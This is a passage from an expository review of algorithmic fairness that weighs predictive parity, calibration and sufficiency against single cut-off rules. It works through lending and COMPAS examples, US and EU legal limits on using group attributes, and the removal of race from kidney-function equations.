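| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |

Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair because it ignores which room people are in, treats people with equal labels equally, and makes the best possible predictions. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including predictive parity, demographic parity and both halves of equalized odds, and satisfies only group calibration. If Hedden is right that the algorithm is perfectly fair, then fairness does not require any of the ten criteria it violates.

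The base rates here are equal, whereas most disputes about fairness criteria begin with unequal ones. The algorithm does better in room A simply because more of the coins there have a chance of heads far from 0.5. Hedden connects this to infra-marginality.

His example leaves open whether fairness requires calibration. He argues separately that it does, because a miscalibrated score would be different evidence about people in different groups. He is concerned more with predictions than with decisions, and he accepts that violating a criterion can be evidence of unfairness. He also admits that the rooms in his example are unlike races or genders, since rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how the coins land.

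Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the labels describe each coin individually. One can find a coin's bias by tossing it many times, but a court cannot release the same defendant repeatedly, so it has to estimate the risk from what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues argue that this may infringe a person's right to be treated as an individual, so predictions about people may have to meet requirements that predictions about coins do not.

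Hedden partly anticipates this. In a second version of his example, an algorithm predicts real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, before people are randomly assigned to rooms. It could base its scores on other people's records and still violate the ten criteria without treating anyone unfairly because of their room. But random assignment guarantees that people's rooms are unrelated to their records, which is not true of race or gender. So the objection still weakens the inference from rooms to real groups. It gives little support to predictive parity in particular, because Viganò and colleagues argue only that some of the criteria may be necessary, and their example is equalized odds.

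In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) disputes the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. People belong to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others. Suppose the 90 people in group B who score 0.6 consist of 45 homeowners, 80% of whom would repay, and 45 renters, 40% of whom would. The score is calibrated for group B but too low for the homeowners and too high for the renters. The reference class problem in philosophy is the question of which group's rate applies to an individual. Hu argues that supporters of calibration assume an answer without giving a reason.

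Calibrating for more groups reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it. Hu points out that one can always define a group containing only the people an imperfect model gets wrong, so only a perfect model is calibrated for every group. Her objection undermines the special status of calibration but gives no reason to prefer predictive parity, because she argues that other group criteria have the same flaw.

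In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen gives a different reason to question the need for calibration. He argues that people do not think a lack of calibration is unfair bias in hiring done without algorithms, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Another difficulty is that fair scores do not guarantee fair decisions, and PPV describes what a bank does with its scores. In *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, Beigang (2022) argues for separating biased predictions, which contain systematic errors about a group, from decisions that are unjust because of how they distribute a good such as loans. On this view, Hedden's coins could settle what makes predictions fair without settling what makes loan decisions fair.

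### The case for a single cut-off

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) recommend making decisions by estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying the same cut-off to everyone.

The cut-off comes from the costs and benefits of each decision. Suppose a repaid loan brings a gain of G and a default a loss of L, and refusing an applicant brings neither. Approving someone with probability p of repaying is worthwhile when

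p × G ≥ (1 − p) × L

which means p ≥ L / (G + L). If a repaid loan earns 7 and a default loses 3, the cut-off is 3/10, or 0.3. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a similar calculation for courts. If preventing a crime is worth twice what it costs to detain a defendant, the court should detain people who have at least a 50% chance of committing one.

This calculation does not depend on the person's group, as long as the costs and benefits are the same for everyone. In the 200-person example, no one scores between 0.2 and 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.3 gives the same decisions as 0.5. A loan to someone in either group who scores 0.6 earns 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 3 = 3 on average. The bank would have no reason to refuse that person merely because fewer people in group B score 0.9.

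Corbett-Davies and Goel add that the benefits and harms of loans and detention often fall mostly on the person's own community. If so, a common cut-off does the most good within each community as well as overall. They reject both equal PPV and equal error rates because these measures depend on people far from the cut-off. In the 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that common fairness definitions typically lead to Pareto-dominated policies, meaning that another policy would be better in some respects and worse in none.

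The argument is strong when its assumptions hold, but Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves list cases where they might fail. A lender may not have enough money for every qualified applicant. A decision about one person may affect others, as when a diverse student body benefits all students. A decision may also do more harm in one group than in another. Citing the legal scholar Aziz Huq, they note that detaining Black defendants might harm society more than detaining white defendants, which could justify different cut-offs.

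Zhang (2022) rejects the idea that courts should always treat people of equal risk alike. Zhang argues that if equality is about how people stand in relation to one another, fairness requires lowering the risk scores of Black defendants. If the scores were calibrated beforehand, lowering them would deliberately miscalibrate them.

These objections could justify different cut-offs for different groups, but they give no reason to choose the cut-offs that would make PPV equal. For example, if a court detained fewer Black defendants because detention harms their communities more, the gap in PPV between groups might widen.

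Corbett-Davies and Goel also think that calibration is not enough. They say that a common cut-off is appealing for reasons mostly unrelated to calibration, and warn that a lender can discriminate with calibrated scores by ignoring relevant information. They use "calibration" for what is called sufficiency here, and point out that even a score of one minus the true risk would satisfy it. A bank that approved the highest scores would then be choosing its worst applicants. Group calibration rules out that extreme case.

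### Which version of the argument survives

Calibrating each group does not guarantee predictive parity. However, if scores are calibrated and the same cut-off is right for everyone, unequal PPVs do not by themselves show that anyone has been treated unfairly.

This weaker claim is a reason not to require predictive parity, but it does not show that the problem of achieving it is solved. Someone who wants an approval or a high-risk label to be equally reliable in every group still has to adjust the decisions. The weaker claim is also less obvious than the original, because it depends on whether two groups deserve the same cut-off. Researchers disagree on that moral question, whereas anyone can check whether a score is calibrated for both groups.

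The coin example also makes the weaker claim look safer than it is, because no one can improve on the labels, while a bank's scores depend on what it chooses to find out. Suppose the bank learns which of the group B members with a score of 0.6 are homeowners and which are renters, and changes the homeowners' score to 0.8 and the renters' to 0.4. With the cut-off still at 0.5, it now refuses the 45 renters. It approves 55 people, of whom 45 would repay, so group B's PPV rises from 63% to 82%, above group A's 75%. Both the old and new scores are calibrated for group B. The original gap came partly from how little the bank knew about its applicants, so a lender that finds a gap should check whether its model is less informative about one group, even if it does not think fairness requires equal PPV.

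## What it takes to equalise predictive value, and who loses by it

The bank with 200 applicants in each group has calibrated scores, but its cut-off of 0.5 gives a PPV of 75% in group A and 63% in group B. It can close this gap only by refusing some people it would like to approve or approving some it would like to refuse.

Suppose the bank raises group B's PPV to 75%. Group B has 10 people who score 0.9, 90 who score 0.6 and 100 who score 0.2. A score of 0.9 is 0.15 above the target and a score of 0.6 is 0.15 below it, so the bank can approve only 10 of the 90 people who score 0.6. It now approves 20 people in group B, of whom 15 would repay. It refuses 80 people it used to approve, and 48 of them would have repaid. Group B's FOR rises from 20% to 38% (68 of 180) while group A's stays at 20%, so equalising PPV has made FOR unequal.

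The bank could instead lower group A's PPV to 63% by lending to about 28 of the 100 people in group A who score 0.2. About 22 of them would default. Nobody would lose a loan, but group B would gain nothing.

If a repaid loan earns 7 and a default loses 3, the bank earns 780 with the single cut-off. Raising group B's PPV to match group A's costs the bank 240, while lowering group A's to match group B's costs only 28. No other common PPV costs less, so the cheapest way for the bank to satisfy predictive parity is to lend carelessly in group A.

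### Why the best rule can refuse the best applicants

A bank whose average loan is profitable should approve as many people as its target PPV allows. Baumann and colleagues show that how it should do this depends on whether the target is above or below the group's base rate.

If the target is above the base rate, the bank starts by approving the applicants most likely to repay and works downwards until the average chance of repayment among those approved falls to the target. This gives an ordinary lower cut-off, and everyone above it gets a loan.

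If the target is below the base rate, approving the whole group would give a PPV that is too high. To bring the average down while refusing as few people as possible, the bank has to refuse those most likely to repay. It therefore sets an upper cut-off and lends to everyone below it. In a group where 60 people have an 80% chance of repaying and 40 have a 50% chance, the base rate is 68%. To reach a PPV of 60%, the bank can approve at most 60 people, made up of all 40 weaker applicants and 20 of the stronger ones, so it refuses 40 people who have an 80% chance of repaying.

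Baumann and colleagues call a rule fair within a group if nobody it selects has a lower probability of the outcome than anyone it rejects from the same group. An upper cut-off violates this most severely, because everyone it rejects has a higher probability than everyone it selects. The best rules for demographic parity and equal opportunity never use an upper cut-off.

### Three simulated populations

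A lender would set its target below a group's base rate only if a higher target cost too much in another group. Baumann and colleagues show when this happens by simulating three populations. Earnings and losses per loan are the same in all three, and they make 0.3 the best single cut-off.

| Population and group | Size | Base rate | PPV with cut-off 0.3 | Who gets a loan under predictive parity | Common PPV |
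|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, disadvantaged | 20,000 | 58% | 65% | 0.27 or more | 64% |
| 1, advantaged | 20,000 | 60% | 63% | 0.33 or more | 64% |
| 2, disadvantaged | 20,000 | 39% | 51% | 0.44 or more | 60% |
| 2, advantaged | 20,000 | 60% | 63% | 0.08 or more | 60% |
| 3, disadvantaged | 20,000 | 39% | 51% | 0.37 or more | 56% |
| 3, advantaged | 2,000 | 60% | 63% | 0.84 or less | 56% |

"Disadvantaged" here means only that the group has the lower base rate. Predictive parity makes loans slightly easier for that group to get in the first population, but harder in the second. The simulation's probability distributions imply that, in the second population, the share of the disadvantaged group who get loans falls from 65% to 41%, while the advantaged group's share rises from 92% to almost 100%. The bank's earnings fall by about 5%. Baumann and colleagues expect the second pattern to be common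 in practice, because if two groups' distributions have similar shapes, the one with the lower base rate usually has the lower PPV too.

The third population is the same as the second, except that the advantaged group is a tenth of the size. Applying a stricter lending standard to 20,000 people to match the PPV of 2,000 would now cost the bank too much, so it lowers the small group's PPV to below that group's base rate. It refuses the best 12% of the small group, about 90% of whom would repay, and lends to members who are almost certain to default.

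A regulator could forbid upper cut-offs. The bank would then have to aim for a PPV of at least 60%, and predictive parity would cost it about 10% of its earnings instead of 7%. The disadvantaged group would also lose, because 41% of its members would get loans instead of 53%. Rejecting the smaller group's best applicants is absurd, but in this population it allows many more people in the larger, disadvantaged group to get loans.

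### Deciding whom to detain

Baumann and colleagues also trained a model on the Broward County data to predict reoffending, and compared white with non-white defendants. In this case, a positive decision means detention. They considered three views of which mistake is worse, each implying a different cut-off.

| | Errors equally bad | Wrongly detaining ten times as bad | Wrongly releasing ten times as bad |
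|---|---|---|---|
| Best single cut-off | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| PPV, white and non-white | 65%, 68% | 92%, 92% | 42%, 50% |
| Cut-offs for equal PPV, white and non-white | 0.52, 0.49 | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.27, 0.05 |
| FOR with those cut-offs, white and non-white | 30%, 33% | 38%, 46% | 18%, 3% |

At a cut-off of 0.85, the model comes very close to predictive parity without any adjustment, but at 0.15 it has a gap of eight points. Baumann and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to call a model fair because its predictive values happen to match, and they apply this criticism to Northpointe's defence of COMPAS.

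Equalising PPV, as in the last column, is worse than leaving the gap. A court that did so would detain non-white defendants with a 5% risk of reoffending and release white defendants with a 26% risk. Detaining more low-risk non-white defendants lowers that group's higher PPV until it matches that of white defendants. Equalising FOR can be just as drastic. In the middle column, it would require releasing white defendants with any risk below 98% while detaining non-white defendants with a risk of 62% or more.

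### When ordinary cut-offs are enough

Zeng and colleagues give a simple way for a lender to tell in advance whether it will face an upper cut-off. The lender finds each group's PPV under the single best cut-off and compares the lowest of these with the highest base rate of any group. If the lowest PPV is at least as high, every optimal rule under predictive parity uses an ordinary lower cut-off in each group, perhaps with a lottery among people exactly at the cut-off.

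The condition holds whenever the best cut-off is at least as high as every base rate, since PPV cannot be lower than the cut-off. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this applies to lending where defaults are very costly, and to hiring or admissions where few applicants are suitable. The 200-person example meets the condition because its lowest PPV, 63%, is above its highest base rate, 47.5%.

The first simulated population also passes the test, since its lowest PPV (63%) is above its highest base rate (60%). The second and third both fail, with a lowest PPV of 51% against a highest base rate of 60%, but only the third needs an upper cut-off. So failing the test shows only that an upper cut-off may be needed. The two populations differ in the relative size of their groups, and a second theorem by Zeng and colleagues explains why this matters.

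Suppose the majority group has a PPV below the minority's base rate. If the bank uses lower cut-offs in both groups, the minority's PPV is at least its base rate, so the majority's PPV has to rise to match. The bank must then refuse some members of the majority who are worth approving. Let δ₂ be the share of the majority who lose out in this way and whose chances are at least δ₁ above the original cut-off. The alternative is to leave the majority alone and refuse the minority's best applicants, and the cost of that shrinks with the size of the minority. Zeng and colleagues prove that the alternative wins whenever the majority's share of the population is above

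2 / (2 + δ₁δ₂)

This limit is very conservative. For the third simulated population it is about 99.6%, but the upper cut-off is already optimal there with a majority of 91%.

Their algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, runs the test before it looks for cut-offs. If the data fail, the algorithm in the conference version of the paper warns that accuracy may suffer. In the preprint, Zeng and colleagues were firmer and recommended considering other fairness measures. If the data pass, the search is quick because a group's PPV never falls as its cut-off rises, so the algorithm can find the matching cut-off by repeatedly halving the search range.

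Zeng and colleagues measured unfairness by adding up how far each group's PPV is from the overall PPV. In simulations with base rates of 20% and 60%, the algorithm reduced this sum from 0.113 to 0.038, and accuracy fell only from 78.1% to 77.8%. When both base rates were 20%, there was no true gap to remove, but the sum was still about 0.05 with or without the algorithm, because chance alone produces disparities of this size in a test set of 5,000.

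They then used photographs of celebrities to predict 27 attributes, with gender as the group. For "attractive", the disparity fell from 0.169 to 0.075 and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. For "big lips", the disparity fell from 0.115 to 0.023 and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Only "young" failed the test. On the Adult and COMPAS data, the algorithm reduced the disparity with almost no loss of accuracy. The evidence from those two datasets is weaker than it looks, because the researchers drew the training, validation and test sets with replacement in proportions that add up to 150%, so the same people probably appeared in more than one set.

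### Making FOR equal as well

The broad version of predictive parity, also called sufficiency of the decision, is less fair to individuals. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule satisfying it is unfair within every group except one.

Once a group's PPV is fixed, its FOR depends only on how many people the bank approves. The FOR is lowest when the bank approves as many people as it can at that PPV, and this minimum usually differs between groups. To equalise the FORs, the bank has to approve fewer people in the group with the lower minimum while keeping that group's PPV the same. Raising the cut-off would raise the PPV, so the bank must instead reject some strong applicants while still approving weaker ones.

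When the bank raised group B's PPV to 75%, that group's FOR rose to 38%. To match both figures in group A, the bank has to cut approvals there from 100 to 52. It could approve 26 of the 50 people who score 0.9 and 26 of the 50 who score 0.6. That would leave 24 people with a 90% chance of repaying without a loan, while 26 people in the same group with a 60% chance get one. Other selections would also work, but each would reject someone while approving a person less likely to repay. The advantaged group was also the one treated this way in all three simulated populations, although Baumann and colleagues note that it could be the disadvantaged group under other costs and benefits.

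Exceptions occur when the groups' lowest FORs happen to coincide. One is the solution in the 200-person example with PPV at 63%. Every applicant the bank refuses, in either group, scores 0.2, so FOR is 20% in both groups and no weaker applicant displaces a stronger one.

Benger and Ligett turn this reasoning into an exact method for scores with a finite number of values. For each group they map every combination of PPV and FOR that some rule could achieve. The best combinations come from approving people in order of their scores, with a lottery at the margin if necessary. Worse ones come from letting a lottery that ignores the scores decide some of the cases, which pulls both PPV and FOR towards the group's base rate. For groups A and B, the lowest achievable FORs include:

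| PPV | Lowest FOR in group A | Lowest FOR in group B | Lowest FOR both can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 39% | 39% |
| 75% | 20% | 38% | 38% |
| 65% | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| 63% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A rule satisfies sufficiency if its combination lies in both groups' regions. The best such combination must lie on the edge of the overlap, which the last column traces. Benger and Ligett's algorithm follows this edge from one end to the other. Between neighbouring breakpoints, the edge has a simple formula, and solving a quadratic equation is enough to find where the groups' curves cross or where the loss is smallest. The algorithm's answer is therefore exact, whereas a grid search over targets is approximate.

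At almost every point on the edge, only one group is at its own limit. That group gets an ordinary cut-off, while the other gets a partly random rule.

### What sufficiency cost on real data

Benger and Ligett tested their algorithm on American credit scores, COMPAS scores and census data on incomes in California. The baseline in each case was a single cut-off at a probability of 50%.

| | Credit scores (white, Black) | COMPAS (white, Black) | Income (men, women) |
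|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 88.19% | 66.29% | 81.90% |
| Accuracy after | 86.76% | 65.63% | 81.67% |
| PPV before | 91%, 79% | 66%, 68% | 80%, 76% |
| PPV after | 91% | 64% | 78% |
| FOR before | 20%, 13% | 33%, 36% | 17%, 14% |
| FOR after | 23% | 33% | 15% |

Accuracy falls by only 1.4 percentage points for credit and by less than one for the others, but accuracy is a poor guide to who loses. In the credit data, PPV rises for Black borrowers and barely changes for white ones, while FOR rises for both. Given fixed base rates, this can only happen if the lender approves fewer people in both groups. The cut-off rises for Black applicants. No cut-off can reproduce the rule for white applicants, so some of them are rejected while others with worse scores are approved.

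For COMPAS, the best rule labels Black defendants high-risk if they score 5 or higher. Their PPV and FOR both fall, so the rule must label more of them high-risk than the baseline did. With a base rate of about 51%, the increase is roughly ten percentage points. White defendants again get a partly random rule. Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern with their own model, where enforcing equal predictive value tended to mean detaining more of the group with the higher base rate.

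The COMPAS figures are only an illustration, since Benger and Ligett assigned each score the average reoffending rate across both groups, then treated that rate as calibrated within each group. In their more realistic income experiment, they trained a model, calibrated it separately for men and women, and tested the resulting rule on new people over 100 random splits of the data. The average PPV gap fell from 3.6 percentage points to 0.5, and the FOR gap from 3.3 to 0.4. Some gap remains because the scores are not perfectly calibrated on new data, but Benger and Ligett prove that neither gap can exceed twice the largest calibration error.

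They also looked for the rule that comes closest to equalized odds while keeping sufficiency. On the credit data, its accuracy was 86.59%, hardly lower than the best available. A lender who has already accepted the loss of accuracy from requiring sufficiency can therefore reduce the difference in error rates somewhat with very little further loss.

### Why more groups make it harder

Each additional group adds conditions for sufficiency. The common PPV has to be above the highest base rate and the common FOR below the lowest, and the scores must be able to achieve both values in every group. Suppose the bank adds a third group with a base rate of 15%. The common FOR would have to be below 15%, but nobody in groups A and B scores less than 0.2, so refused applicants in those groups can't have a repayment rate that low. No rule that approves some people and refuses others in every group can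 then satisfy sufficiency.

Baumann and colleagues point out that even when a solution exists, a smaller overlap forces groups further from their own best rules, which increases unfairness within them. Benger and Ligett suggest minimising the differences in such cases instead of requiring exact equality. Equalising PPV alone is less demanding, since the bank only needs a target between the lowest and highest scores of every group.

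Benger and Ligett note that the bank can always satisfy sufficiency trivially by approving everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The first group then has no refusals and the second has no approvals, so there is nothing to compare between them. Because even this rule satisfies sufficiency, a definition of fairness needs other requirements as well.

### Leaving some decisions to someone else

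The bank could also avoid the conflict by deferring some cases to a separate process. In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018), Canetti and colleagues show that no general method can equalise PPV across groups by adjusting the decisions made from calibrated scores. But if the algorithm may defer some cases, it can equalise PPV, FOR and both error rates among the cases it decides.

The 200-person example shows how this is possible. Suppose the bank defers everyone who scores 0.6, approves those who score 0.9 and refuses those who score 0.2. PPV is then 90% and FOR is 20% in both groups. The true positive rates still differ, at 69% in group A and 31% in group B, because group A has 50 top scorers and group B has 10. If the bank also defers 40 of the top scorers in group A, each group is left with 10 people at 0.9 and 100 at 0.2, so every rate is equal across the groups.

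This does not contradict Chouldechova's impossibility result, because deferral has made the base rates equal among the people who remain. The bank has deferred 90 people in each group, including 40 whom it could have approved with confidence. The fairness of the whole system depends on what happens to the people deferred. If a loan officer approves everyone with at least a 50% chance, the final decisions are the same as under the original cut-off, and the PPVs are again 75% and 63%.

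Abstention can also be useful because some cases are too uncertain for a model to decide, but it can still be unfair. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that letting a model abstain when its confidence is low can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, and can lower accuracy in some of them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that confidence-based abstention affects small subgroups unevenly.

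Group calibration offers some protection here. If a score means the same thing in every group, the people with the most uncertain scores are the ones the model most often gets wrong, whichever group they belong to, so setting them aside raises accuracy in each group. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for models that predict a quantity rather than a yes or no. If the features the model uses satisfy sufficiency, its performance improves for every subgroup as it abstains more. According to Zeng and colleagues, Lee and colleagues had linked sufficiency to fair abstention in classification the same year.

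### A neglected problem or a poor goal

These results arguably show that researchers were wrong to treat predictive parity as solved. Even after calibrating each group, accepting everyone above their group's cut-off is not always the best rule. Until 2022, a regulator who demanded equal PPV would not have known that a lender might comply by turning away its safest applicants, or that the loss of accuracy is often small.

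One could also conclude that few people should want to equalise predictive value. In *Fair Machine Learning Through Post-processing*, a 2023 summary of their work, Baumann, Hannák and Heitz argue that people who would repay, or who would not reoffend, usually have a stronger moral claim to the better decision. A rule that releases high-risk defendants and detains low-risk ones from the same group favours those with the weaker claim. They warn that imposing predictive parity on decision-makers who maximise their own benefit may lead to "ethically problematic outcomes". Predictive parity can also harm disadvantaged groups. In the second simulated population they receive fewer loans under it, and in the Broward County data it can lead to the detention of people who would otherwise be released.

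As Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, equalized odds can also require lotteries, so it too can favour a weaker applicant over a stronger one from the same group. Upper cut-offs are more specific to predictive parity, but they appear only when base rates are far apart and the groups differ enough in size, and the test devised by Zeng and colleagues can rule them out beforehand. The objection about disadvantaged groups is harder to answer, because neither way of correcting a group's PPV does much for the people a fairness requirement is supposed to help. When the PPV is too low, the lender has to refuse more of the group's members, and when it is too high, the lender can lower it by approving people who will probably default.

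The second reading is therefore the stronger one on enforcement, but it depends on the first. The case against enforcing predictive parity rests largely on upper cut-offs, lotteries and higher bars for disadvantaged groups. Researchers found these only by working out what the best rules look like, and would have had no reason to suspect them if they had stopped at calibration. The case against measuring PPV is also weaker than the case against equalising it, since a gap can still be a sign that a lender knows too little about one group.

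## Whether the group attribute can be used

A bank that sets separate cut-offs for two groups, or corrects their scores separately, must know each applicant's group. The law often forbids decision-makers to use that information, and some organisations never collect it. How much they lose without it depends on whether they need it to audit a model, to train it, or to decide about a particular person.

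### Auditing, training and deciding

An audit requires the least data. If the bank knows the group of a sample of past borrowers, it can compare PPV and calibration between groups and choose the model or common cut-off that does best. It still has to apply one rule to everyone, which can reduce its earnings. In the example with 200 applicants in each group, the only common cut-off that equalises PPV is 0.9. The bank would then approve 60 people instead of 200 and earn 360 instead of 780. If it could treat the groups differently, it could equalise PPV and still earn 752.

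During training, the bank can use group data to shape the model, for example by penalising poor calibration in whichever group the model fits worst. But if the finished model does not receive the group attribute, two applicants with the same features get the same score even if they belong to different groups.

Per-group calibration and models that take the group attribute as a feature both require the attribute when a decision is made. They can give different scores to two people who differ only in their group, which makes these methods powerful but is also what discrimination law most directly forbids.

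### American law on credit, hiring and sentencing

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the Act through Regulation B. According to *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, guidance from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, creditors generally may not consider any of these characteristics in a system for evaluating creditworthiness. A bank therefore generally cannot calibrate credit scores separately by race or sex, even if doing so would raise a disadvantaged group's scores.

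The rules on age are looser. Regulation B (GPO, 2014) lets creditors use age in a credit scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", as long as the system does not count old age against an applicant. Congress and regulators have thus accepted one predictive group attribute with a safeguard, but not race or sex.

Auditing is easier to do lawfully. CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a lender that is testing its own compliance to use information it could not otherwise collect. Mortgage lenders also have to ask applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders. It is less clear whether a lender may use group data for training, because the rule concerns the evaluation of applicants and does not specifically address a model that is trained on group data but never receives it for a new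 applicant.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the amendments restrict special purpose credit programs at for-profit lenders. These programs can reserve credit for members of a disadvantaged group, so they had been an important exception to the ban on considering group membership. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change practically eliminates these programs at for-profit lenders.

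The amendments face challenges in two federal courts. NCLC describes one case in Washington, D.C., and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two community organisations filed another in Massachusetts on October 29. The ban on scoring applicants by race or sex is older than the amendments, so it should remain whichever side wins. But lenders now have less legal reason to audit their models, because the amended rule no longer recognises liability for unequal effects alone.

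Employment law is more explicit about adjusting scores. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service ranked people who took its aptitude test against others of their own race, and employers saw only these rankings. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was objecting to an adjustment that pushed selection rates towards demographic parity, but the wording also covers adjustments that would make scores equally predictive. The Act therefore prohibits both per-group calibration and the separate cut-offs that equal PPV usually requires, at least where a model's score counts as an employment test.

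Employers have more freedom before anyone takes the test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court said that an employer may consider how to design a test to give people of every race a fair opportunity. This suggests that American employers can use group data to compare possible tests, even though they cannot use it to alter a candidate's result.

Courts have been more willing to accept sex as a factor in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued that a Wisconsin court had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS score that took his sex into account. The two sides disagreed about whether COMPAS used sex to predict reoffending or only to compare defendants with others of the same sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument either way, reasoning that including sex made the scores more accurate, which served both defendants and courts. It added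 that he had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him.

That reasoning resembles the argument for group calibration. A risk score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk, as the Broward County data suggested. But Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that most directly limits distinctions by sex, and the ruling binds only Wisconsin courts. The ruling offers little support for using race, which American courts examine much more strictly than the use of sex.

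### Sensitive data under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, much of the difficulty is in processing the data at all, because data protection law generally forbids organisations to process special categories of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act created an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, if they needed the data to detect and correct bias.

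The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a, which took effect on July 27, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new article also covers organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Union reasoned that bias can come from how organisations use a system as well as from how a provider builds it. The article applies to these additional organisations only if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination.

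Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet the same conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- technical limits prevent re-use, and security measures such as pseudonymisation protect the data;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
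- its records explain why processing the data was strictly necessary.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary. The Council and the European Parliament raised this to strict necessity (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Two European data protection bodies had recommended the stricter standard in January, according to National Law Review. The same regulation postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, but providers can already use Article 4a to prepare for them.

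Article 4a suits auditing and training well. A bank could collect the ethnicity of a sample of borrowers, find a gap in calibration, retrain its model and delete the data. The article suits per-group calibration less well, because the bank would need the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as it used the model. The bank could argue that each adjusted score corrects a bias, but the requirement to delete the data suggests that the article is meant for temporary use. Article 4a also permits only the processing of data, and does not create an exception to the laws against treating people differently because of their ethnicity.

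Sex is not a special category, so Article 4a does not govern it, but other laws can still prevent its use. In 2011, the EU's highest court ended an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when their risks differed.

### Race in the kidney equation

Medicine provides an example of removing a group attribute that was already in use. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle, to estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood. In the studies behind an influential 2009 equation, Black participants had better kidney function on average than others with the same creatinine level, age and sex. The equation therefore multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.159.

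Patients in the United States can generally start accumulating time on the transplant waiting list once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the adjustment received 21 and had to wait. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that did not include race.

Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equation, compared it with directly measured kidney function. These are the median errors, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size:

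| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.5 |

Median error shows a similar pattern, though it is not quite the same as calibration. Removing race more than doubled the difference in median error between the groups. Refitting the equation hardly reduced that difference, but divided the error more evenly between them.

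Supporters of the change argue that race is a crude social category that doctors may record inconsistently and that fits patients of mixed ancestry poorly. They also point out that overestimating kidney function has different consequences from underestimating it. The old equation overestimated it in Black patients, which could delay specialist care and transplants for a group that already had high rates of kidney failure. In 2023, the American transplant network required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old equations had delayed.

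Critics reply that underestimating kidney function is also harmful. A patient might receive too low a dose of a drug, lose access to a treatment or be unable to donate a kidney. The new equation overestimates other patients' kidney function by more than the old one did, which may delay care for some of them.

A better measurement reduces the conflict. Cystatin C is a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both substances, without race, was more accurate than one using creatinine alone and left smaller differences between the groups. Group attributes are often useful only because they stand in for something unmeasured, and measuring it can make the attribute unnecessary.

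### Why some scores cannot be fair without the attribute

Without a better measurement, removing the attribute can make sufficiency impossible. The bank in the earlier example knows only applicants' incomes. The two groups have the same mix of incomes, but group 1's repayment rate is 30 percentage points higher at each income level. At any score the bank computes from income, both groups have the same mix of incomes, so group 1's repayment rate is 30 points higher. Approved applicants also have the same mix of incomes in both groups, so the groups' PPVs differ by 30 points whichever incomes the bank accepts.

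Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, proved a general version of this result in 2025. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. Their theorem covers any score R that the bank computes from the features X without the group A. If

I(A; X) < I(A; Y)

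then R cannot satisfy sufficiency. In other words, sufficiency is impossible if the features reveal less about a person's group than the outcome does.

The proof adds up in two ways what the score and the outcome together reveal about the group:

I(A; R) + I(A; Y | R) = I(A; Y) + I(A; R | Y)

The term I(A; Y | R) is what the outcome still reveals about the group once the score is known. Sufficiency requires it to be zero. Rearranging gives

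I(A; Y | R) = I(A; Y) − I(A; R) + I(A; R | Y)

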